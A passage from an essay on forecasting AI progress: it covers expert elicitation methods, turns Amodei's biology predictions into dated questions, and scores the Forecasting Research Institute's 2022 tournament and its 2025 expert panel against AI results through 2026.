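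Before averaging the experts' ranges, the organisers have to convert them to the same confidence level. Suppose an expert thinks AI will draft 35% of American radiology reports in 2030, and is 70% sure that the figure will be between 20% and 60%. To turn this into a 90% range, the organisers multiply the distance on each side of the best guess by 90/70. The lower limit becomes 35 − 15 × 90/70, or about 16%, and the upper limit becomes 35 + 25 × 90/70, or about 67%.

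*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* describes a test in which 76 people with varying knowledge of the Great Barrier Reef, randomly assigned to eight groups, estimated 14 future events there. It reports that the method improved their judgements, which the researchers scored after the events. But everyone used IDEA, so the test can't show that it works better than Delphi or Cooke's model. The researchers could also wait for the events before scoring the estimates, which isn't practical for a forecast about 2060. Discussion can correct misunderstandings of a question, but if all the experts share a wrong assumption about AI, it may only make them more confident in that assumption.

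### Conditional trees

A conditional tree breaks a question about the distant future into questions about nearer events. The organisers ask an expert which events in the next few years would most change the expert's answer, how likely each event is, and how the expert would answer if it did or didn't happen. The organisers can then repeat the process along each branch.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to an AI catastrophe by 2100. She sees a 20% chance of a certain warning sign by 2030, and would raise her estimate to 30% if it appeared and lower it to 5% if it didn't. Her answers are consistent, because 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% is 10%. On average, learning whether the sign had appeared would change her estimate by 8 percentage points (0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5). If a new test score would change it only to 11% or 9%, the warning sign is far more useful to watch.

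In *Conditional Trees*, written for the Forecasting Research Institute, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried this on the risk from AI. The long-range question was whether AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100, according to the forecasting website Metaculus (*Conditional Trees*, 2024). The researchers interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, who came up with 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much each answer would change their minds about the long-range question. The average question due to resolve by 2030 was nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting websites.

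This is evidence that the questions are better, but it does not yet show that they improve forecasts. The superforecasters were estimating their own future reactions, and nobody can check their forecasts of human extinction for decades. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that people worried about AI mostly chose questions about research on controlling it, while sceptics chose questions about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of harm. A single tree of questions may therefore fail to change one group's views.

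### The claims in "Machines of Loving Grace"

These methods all need questions precise enough to answer, and long-range visions rarely contain them. Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace" is a good one to turn into such questions because it is more detailed than most. Its boldest predictions are about biology.

Amodei expects powerful AI to do nearly everything a biologist does, including designing experiments and directing people or robots to carry them out. He thinks perhaps one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique, drives over half of biology's progress. Many of these discoveries could have come sooner. Biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s, for example, but took 25 more years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. Amodei guesses that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast, which would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress into 5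 to 10. He doubts it could make a century's progress in one year, because experiments take time and some depend on the results of others.

| Amodei's claim | How firmly he puts it | Whether a judge could mark it as written |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease | "not radical to imagine" | Only after defining "nearly all" |
| Cancer cases and deaths fall by 95% or more | "seem possible" | Yes, given a place and a date |
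| Prevention of most genetic disease, and cures for most people who have it | "likely" for prevention, "may" for cures | Only after defining "most" |
| Prevention of Alzheimer's disease | "a good chance", "eventually" | Only with a date and a standard of success |
| Better treatment of most other illnesses | Expected, because most seem easier than cancer | Almost any progress would count |
| People control their weight, appearance and reproduction | "I suspect" | No |
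| The human lifespan doubles to 150 | "on trend" | Not within ten years |

Amodei's whole list assumes that everything goes right, and the 5 to 10 years begin only when powerful AI exists. Gizmodo's *Anthropic CEO Hilariously Claims AI Will Double Human Lifespans Within a Decade* quotes his guess, made at Davos in January 2025, that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things "by 2026 or 2027". He also repeated the condition, saying biology could make a century of progress in five or ten years "if we really get this AI stuff right". If powerful AI arrives at the end of 2027, the ten years end at the end of 2037.

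### Three questions with dates

Amodei's predictions are conditional on powerful AI, so the questions below are void unless a panel of judges, appointed in advance, agrees before 2028 that some AI system meets his definition of it.

| Subject | Question | What settles it | Early sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | Will the American death rate from cancer, adjusted for age, be at least 95% lower in 2037 than in 2024? | The government's final death statistics for the two years | The rate falls by at least 5% in a single year by 2031 |
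| Alzheimer's | By the end of 2037, will the US drug regulator approve a treatment that cut new cases by at least 80% in a randomised trial of people without symptoms? | The regulator's published approval documents | A trial large enough to show this begins by mid-2032 |
| Lifespan | By the end of 2037, will a randomised trial show that a treatment at least halves deaths from all causes over three years in people over 65? | The published trial, checked by two independent statisticians | The regulator accepts a measure of biological ageing as evidence in drug trials by the end of 2030 |

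The cancer question uses Amodei's own figure, a 95% fall in death rates, which is bolder than his argument for it. He says death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. At that pace they would fall by 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100, and a 95% fall would take 148 years. Even a century of progress at the recent pace, compressed into a decade, would therefore not be enough. To fall by 95% in ten years, the rate would have to drop by about 26% every year. If it were 64% lower in 2037, the answer to the question would be no, although Amodei would have been right about the lower end of his "50-100 years". It would be better to ask about several sizes of decline, including the 23% that the current trend would produce by 2037.

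The early sign for Alzheimer's comes from counting back from the deadline. One large prevention trial of the past decade treated people for about four and a half years. If analysis and approval took another year, a similar trial would have to start by mid-2032.

The lifespan claim is the hardest to turn into a question for experts, since a baby born in 2037 won't turn 150 until 2187. Amodei concedes in a note that people may not know within the 5 to 10 years whether they have doubled the lifespan. Experts could instead be asked whether the risk of dying will halve at every age, but that is far weaker than his claim. An adult's risk of dying roughly doubles every eight years, so halving it adds only about eight years of life. Adding 75 years would require a risk several hundred times lower. An early sign would be a reliable measure of ageing, which Amodei guesses is what the field needs most,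 because researchers could then test treatments without waiting decades.

### What the questions leave out

Amodei wrote that a 95% fall in cancer "seems possible", but the question is whether it will happen, and he could answer 10% without contradicting himself. Until he or someone else attaches probabilities to the questions, their answers can show whether the events happened but not whether he was a good forecaster.

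The questions also leave out Amodei's central claim of "fifty to a hundred years of progress", which compares the real world with one in which biologists worked without powerful AI. Nobody will ever observe that second world. The questions don't cover what caused a change either, so a fall in cancer deaths would count even if it came mostly from people giving up smoking. A war or a ban on AI research could produce three "no" answers without showing that Amodei was wrong about biology, because he was describing a future in which things go well.

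The questions depend on choices he didn't make, such as the 80% standard for Alzheimer's and the use of American figures. They also cover only a small part of the essay. All three answers could be no even if AI brings reliable vaccines for malaria and tuberculosis and cures for most genetic diseases by 2037.

Asking many more questions would recover some of that breadth, and AI is making them easier to write. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to write 1,499 questions about real events and resolve them several months later. The same approach could produce a hundred questions about trials, approvals and death rates from this essay, though someone would still have to decide which matter most.

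### Biomedical scientists' objections

Amodei has worked in biology and neuroscience, so he knows this work better than Hinton knew radiology. But many biologists doubt that AI will change their field so quickly. Amodei says the objection he hears most is that AI can analyse data better but can't produce more or better data. He replies that powerful AI would run the experiments too. That answers part of the objection, but he accepts that cells take days or weeks to grow and that human trials often take years.

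Steven Salzberg, a computational biologist, objects to the evidence from existing systems. In *AI badly needs a dose of skepticism*, he writes that nobody has independently verified the predictions in recent papers on AI models of DNA, and that none of the papers offers any insight into human biology. His objection is a good reason to require that an independent laboratory confirm a result before anyone treats it as an early sign that Amodei is right, though it doesn't refute a claim about much more capable AI.

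The Human Genome Project is a discouraging precedent. Tech Policy Press' *The Silicon Illusion* recalls that people expected it to lead to many new medicines, and that it fell short of the most optimistic promises. In 2008 a scientist at a large drug company wrote that nothing companies had tried, including mergers and reorganisations, had increased their output of new medicines. Amodei could fairly reply that the genome gave biologists more data, while powerful AI would give them the equivalent of millions more colleagues. But the case shows that a great advance in knowledge can take decades to reach patients.

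Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work. When a treatment works very well, regulators can move fast, as they did when they approved COVID vaccines within nine months. But those trials were quick partly because so many people were catching COVID that researchers could compare the vaccinated and unvaccinated groups within months. Alzheimer's develops over many years, so however good a preventive drug is, researchers can't tell that it works until some of the people who don't receive it fall ill.

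## Two forecasting panels scored against AI progress

Nobody can score the three questions drawn from Amodei's essay before 2037. But the Forecasting Research Institute has run two large panels on nearer-term events, one in 2022 and one since June 2025, and some of the outcomes are now known.

### How the 2022 tournament worked

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters. The rest were experts, mostly on threats to humanity such as AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change.

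According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next, the organisers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the members of the merged groups debated the questions again and submitted new individual forecasts. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

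The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so they offered bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts.

The experts who finished were an unusual group. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Another quoted the finding that 42% of experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Many members of that movement worry about AI. Some questions also had very few respondents. Hadshar, who worked with the institute to write up the tournament's predicted dates for AI, reports that only five AI specialists answered its main question about AGI.

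### Four results that surprised both groups

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI results.

| What happened | Experts in the field | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
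| AI's score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions on dozens of subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, questions about long passages of text | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** |

For the three tests, the percentages must mean the chance of a score at least as high as the real one, because nobody would give 43.5% to one exact score. A well-calibrated forecaster's percentages should average about 50% over many questions, because some forecasts will be too high and others too low. The experts' 24.6% is therefore not as bad as it looks, but AI progressed faster than both groups' median forecasts all four times.

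An earlier experiment had a similar result. Sarma and colleagues describe how the researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of MATH and other tests from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters working through the company Hypermind underestimated progress the most, and still did so in the second year, when machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved. Steinhardt himself and the crowd on the website Metaculus made the best calibrated forecasts.

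But the tournament's forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, whereas superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

In both fields, the experts expected more from the technology than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology. The AI experts may therefore have done better partly because specialists tend to be optimistic about their own subject, and the more optimistic forecasts about AI were closer to what happened.

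### Why the median helped

Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public, whose typical score would have ranked around the 3rd percentile of the participants.

But individual participants failed to beat two simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that these methods did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. A forecaster can sensibly give each of twenty unlikely events a 5% chance and still score worse than a rule that always predicts "no", if none of them happens.

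The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. There was weak evidence that it beat the assumption of no change, but none that it beat extending the trend.

Taking the median helps most when some estimates are too high and others too low. Suppose five people estimate a number that turns out to be 10, and they say 2, 6, 9, 13 and 20. They are wrong by 5.2 on average, but their median of 9 is wrong by only 1. If they had all guessed too low, at 2, 4, 6, 7 and 9, they would be wrong by 4.4 on average and their median would be wrong by 4. On the AI questions most people guessed too low, so combining their answers couldn't help much.

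### Short-range accuracy and views about 2100

The organisers also wanted to know whether accuracy on short-range questions shows whose long-range judgement to trust. The median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of argument. Few people changed their minds, even though they had a financial reason to persuade opponents. RAND's Delphi panels, by contrast, had drawn closer together. Some participants in the 2025 study blamed the format, in which they exchanged written comments with mostly anonymous teammates and could wait more than a week for a reply.

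Participants' accuracy on the first 38 questions to resolve had almost no correlation with how much risk they saw in the coming century, so these scores can't be used to choose between the worried and the unworried. Short-range accuracy may still be relevant to long-range judgement, because both groups could have given similar answers to the questions that resolved.

Karger and colleagues found that people who were very worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. If they and less worried forecasters thought some test result equally likely, the outcome can't show which group is right about 2100. Similarly, in a separate Epoch AI survey of AI forecasts for 2025, respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

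More evidence could come from a tournament question due in 2030, on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the five AI specialists gave it 9%. A "yes" would favor the specialists by a factor of nine, but a "no" would favor the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.09 (0.99 ÷ 0.91), which would be weak evidence that they are the better forecasters.

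The long-range answers also depended heavily on wording. The median superforecaster gave a 21% chance that Bostrom would say by 2050 that AGI existed. In a survey soon after the tournament, superforecasters gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or change the world as much. The later date should have raised the probability, but the stricter definition apparently lowered it by more.

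### The panel that began in 2025

The institute's second project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, surveys the same people repeatedly over three years. Murphy and colleagues recruited 339 experts whom policymakers might consult, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists. About 60 superforecasters and 1,000 members of the public answer the same questions for comparison.

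Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first surveys. Their forecasts differed little between kinds of expert but a lot between individuals. Disagreement between individuals accounted for about half the total variation, so a median forecast alone doesn't show how widely opinions ranged.

| Question | Median expert | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 75% by 2030 | About 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
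| Best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 | At least 33% by early 2026 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 2026 |
| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize problem | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040 | Solved in September 2026 |

The FrontierMath forecast was the clearest miss. Only 23% of experts expected AI to score at least 90% by the end of 2030, and it did so more than four years early. The median member of the public expected a score of 50% by 2030.

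Forecasts of programming ability went out of date even faster. Panelists answered the LiveCodeBench question in November and December 2025. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, the level the median expert had expected at the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Todd gives a higher figure, 53%, for the best score at the end of 2025.

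However, a commenter pointed out that the score came from only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, so each problem was worth almost seven percentage points. Earlier models had solved only one problem each, but together they had solved three. The jump from one problem to five therefore exaggerated the change in what AI as a whole could do.

The panel did better on METR's time horizon. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record at 80% success was 1.5 hours. On 8 May METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model, close to what experts had expected by the end of December. By October, Todd thought his own higher forecast of six hours by the end of the year was on track.

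Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) discusses a survey that asked superforecasters when AI would beat them on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting skill. The panel's groups gave median dates between 2028 and 2033. De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports the Forecasting Research Institute's July 2026 announcement that AI had probably matched skilled human forecasters on the test. AI may not have beaten superforecasters yet, but even the earliest of those dates now looks cautious.

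### The Millennium Prize forecast

In September 2026, OpenAI's AI solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven Millennium Prize problems, followed in November. About a year earlier, the panel's median expert had given AI a 20% chance of even substantially helping with one of the seven by 2030.

That forecast has a Brier score of 0.64 if the judges count the September result. The forecast of 10% by 2027 scores 0.81, and the forecast of 60% by 2040 scores 0.16. The researchers in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey were even further off.

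The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that many panelists with low forecasts started from the base rate for mathematicians, who had solved one of the seven problems in the 25 years since the prize began, or about 4% a year. Continuing that rate from September 2025 gives 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by the end of 2030 and 46% by the end of 2040. The median expert's forecasts for the first two dates, 10% and 20%, are almost the same. In effect, the panel gave AI about the same chance in the next few years as mathematicians had had in the past, and expected it to make a difference only later.

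Some low forecasts reflected the prize's slow award process more than doubts about AI. The rules require at least two years between publication and any award, and the only award so far took more than seven. Panelists argued that this made the early dates almost impossible, whatever AI could do. If the judges wait for the award, the 2027 question will resolve "no", and the panel will score well for a forecast that gave readers the wrong idea about AI.

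Panelists also disagreed about whether AI could do original mathematics. One wrote that AI could apply known techniques, but only to get results that leading mathematicians would find very easy. Others thought mathematics would suit AI well because anyone can verify a proof. This second group was right, and their reason was specific enough for a careful reader to test on easier problems before September 2026.

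Panelists with higher forecasts often cited Google DeepMind's leader, Hassabis, who had said in January 2025 that the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes, and might need "a year or year and a half". Panelists with low forecasts mostly ignored his statement or dismissed it as corporate talk. One of them cited the head of the institute that awards the prize, who said in June 2025, "We're very far away from AI being able to say anything serious".

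Hassabis's eighteen-month deadline passed in July 2026, and OpenAI solved the problem two months later. His claim about his own company was therefore wrong as worded, but it would have been a far better guide than the base rate. His statement deserved more weight than a general prediction about AGI because it described work he could see in progress, named a result anyone could recognise, and set a short deadline, so he would soon have been embarrassed if nothing came of it.

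### A median date of 2050 for AGI

In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published its eighth survey, which asked about AGI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labour it replaces.

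The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they would, the median expert gave a 25% chance of agreement by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a slightly earlier median date of 2047.

The headline date of 2050 leaves out the 20% chance that it won't happen this century. With that included, the probability is only about 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and reaches 50% in the late 2050s. The same calculation gives about 20% by 2039.

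The panel's date is much later than those from company leaders, partly because its definition of AGI is stricter. Shane Legg's "Minimal AGI" has to do what people can typically do, while the panel's AGI has to beat top professionals in every office job. If AI still fell short in one occupation, the panel's date would be delayed.

The question also depends on what panelists will say. In the first survey, Murphy and colleagues asked which of three descriptions of AI progress panelists would choose in 2030, and reported a 23% chance of the fastest one. But someone who expects 23% of the panel to choose a description may see almost no chance that it will be the most popular choice. After readers objected to how the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* presented this result, the institute revised its report.

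Panelists have changed their minds only a little as AI has improved. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, they rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. The average expert rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the average superforecaster rating from 7.50 to 7.89. That may be too little, given how far AI had exceeded their forecasts, but someone who doubts that higher test scores lead to effects on society had no reason to raise their rating much further.

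### Explanations for the underestimates

The organisers of these panels did most of what they should have. They fixed the questions in advance, asked for probabilities, collected everyone's answers and published the misses. Yet the panels underestimated AI's abilities, and their errors were larger than those of some narratives. The "AI 2027" team estimated in August that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the pace it had predicted, which is a far smaller error than the panel's four-year miss on FrontierMath.

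The comparison is a little unfair to the panels. People still discuss "AI 2027" partly because it has done well, while a panel can't hide its bad forecasts. Narratives have also underestimated progress at times. Todd notes that "AI 2027" predicted the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. The superforecasters predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic together would reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Still, the panels' errors about capability were large and mostly in one direction.

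Reliance on past rates partly explains this. In 2022 one tournament team wrote that its members disagreed mainly about whether to project from recent trends or take "the long view", based on about 75 years of overoptimistic predictions about AI. The founders' missed deadlines are a good reason to distrust confidently stated dates, but they are of little use in predicting how quickly a particular test score will rise once a method is working.

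The time horizon forecasts show the same pattern. Going from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours in December would mean doubling about every seven months. That is close to the average rate from 2019 to 2025, which was a little less than two doublings a year according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a researcher at METR. The researcher had made forecasts for 2026 with that rate in mind, but a month or so later the forecasts already felt "much too conservative". Todd made a similar mistake in early 2025, when he set many of his forecasts halfway between the old trend and a faster one that had begun in 2024.

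Experts seem to have expected progress to slow after 2026. If the horizon kept doubling every seven months from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, it would reach eight hours in about September 2027, but the median expert gave 2030. Superforecasters gave 2028, which was closer to an extension of their own forecast.

Organisers sometimes also gave panelists an outdated starting figure. Murphy and colleagues told them that generative AI assisted 2% of American work hours, but a later version of the study behind that figure implied about 4%. According to Todd, most panelists expected 4% by the end of 2025, and the real figure was 5.7%. Part of their error therefore came from starting with too low a figure.

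Another possible explanation is that progress on a test often follows an S-curve, slow at first, fast in the middle and slow again near the top. Suppose a model's odds of answering a question correctly quadruple every six months. If it starts at 2%, its next five scores will be about 8%, 25%, 57%, 84% and 95%. Someone who saw only the first rise and expected the same gain in points every six months would predict about 30% for the last score. Todd says he hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%.

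FrontierMath gives a rough test of this explanation. Epoch AI reports a best score of 24% in December 2024, after OpenAI announced its o3 model, and 40.7% a year later, which means the odds of a correct answer slightly more than doubled. At that rate, the score would have reached about 55% in September 2026, so an S-curve alone doesn't explain the actual score of 94%. But the best score just before o3 was 2%, and a curve that starts there reaches about 90% by September. Whether progress seems to have sped up in 2026 or merely continued therefore depends on whether the curve starts before or after the o3 announcement. Even the slower curve passes 95% before the end of 2030, so the median expert's forecast of 75% was too low on either curve.

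The misses may also represent fewer separate errors than they appear to. If the tournament's four AI questions were independent, a well-calibrated group would have only about a 1 in 600 chance of assigning every actual result a probability of 20.1% or less, as the superforecasters did (0.201⁴). But better language models raise scores on all such tests together. If the four results were a single surprise, the chance could be as high as one in five. The later panel's misses in mathematics and programming are related in the same way, and both panels covered the same boom in AI. The misses are good evidence that forecasters underestimated AI progress in this period, but much weaker evidence that they always underestimate it.

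People can also forecast AI tests well. Epoch AI reviewed 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025, and the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, almost exactly right. The forecasts were slightly too low for a test of machine learning research, too high for a test of fixing software bugs, and 20 points too low for a cybersecurity test. But people were forecasting only a year ahead, and half of them expected human-level AI by 2030, so a group this optimistic would probably have guessed far too high in a slower year. Even this group expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year, when they were actually earning $30.4 billion.

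### Where the panels did well

The panels look better on questions about society. Most forecasters, like Todd, were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. Inferring mass unemployment from AI's success in mathematics would have been a serious mistake. Tournament participants were also right to give low probabilities to many dramatic events that didn't happen.

These successes deserve only modest credit, because a forecast of no change would also have been right. They are more impressive compared with the predictions of company leaders and enthusiasts who expected AI to transform workplaces in 2025. But a forecaster who expects little change in everything will be right about GDP and wrong about mathematics, so we can't tell from these results whether the forecasters understood why the economy moves slowly or just expected little change in general.

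Both panels face harder tests in 2030. The median expert on the newer panel expects AI to assist with 18% of American work hours by then and to use 7% of the country's electricity, up from about 1%. The tournament has questions due the same year on how many people in rich countries are in the labour force and how much of American GDP comes from software and information services. Assuming no change would give very different answers on at least work hours and electricity, so those questions will test whether the panels can predict how quickly AI spreads as well as when it doesn't.
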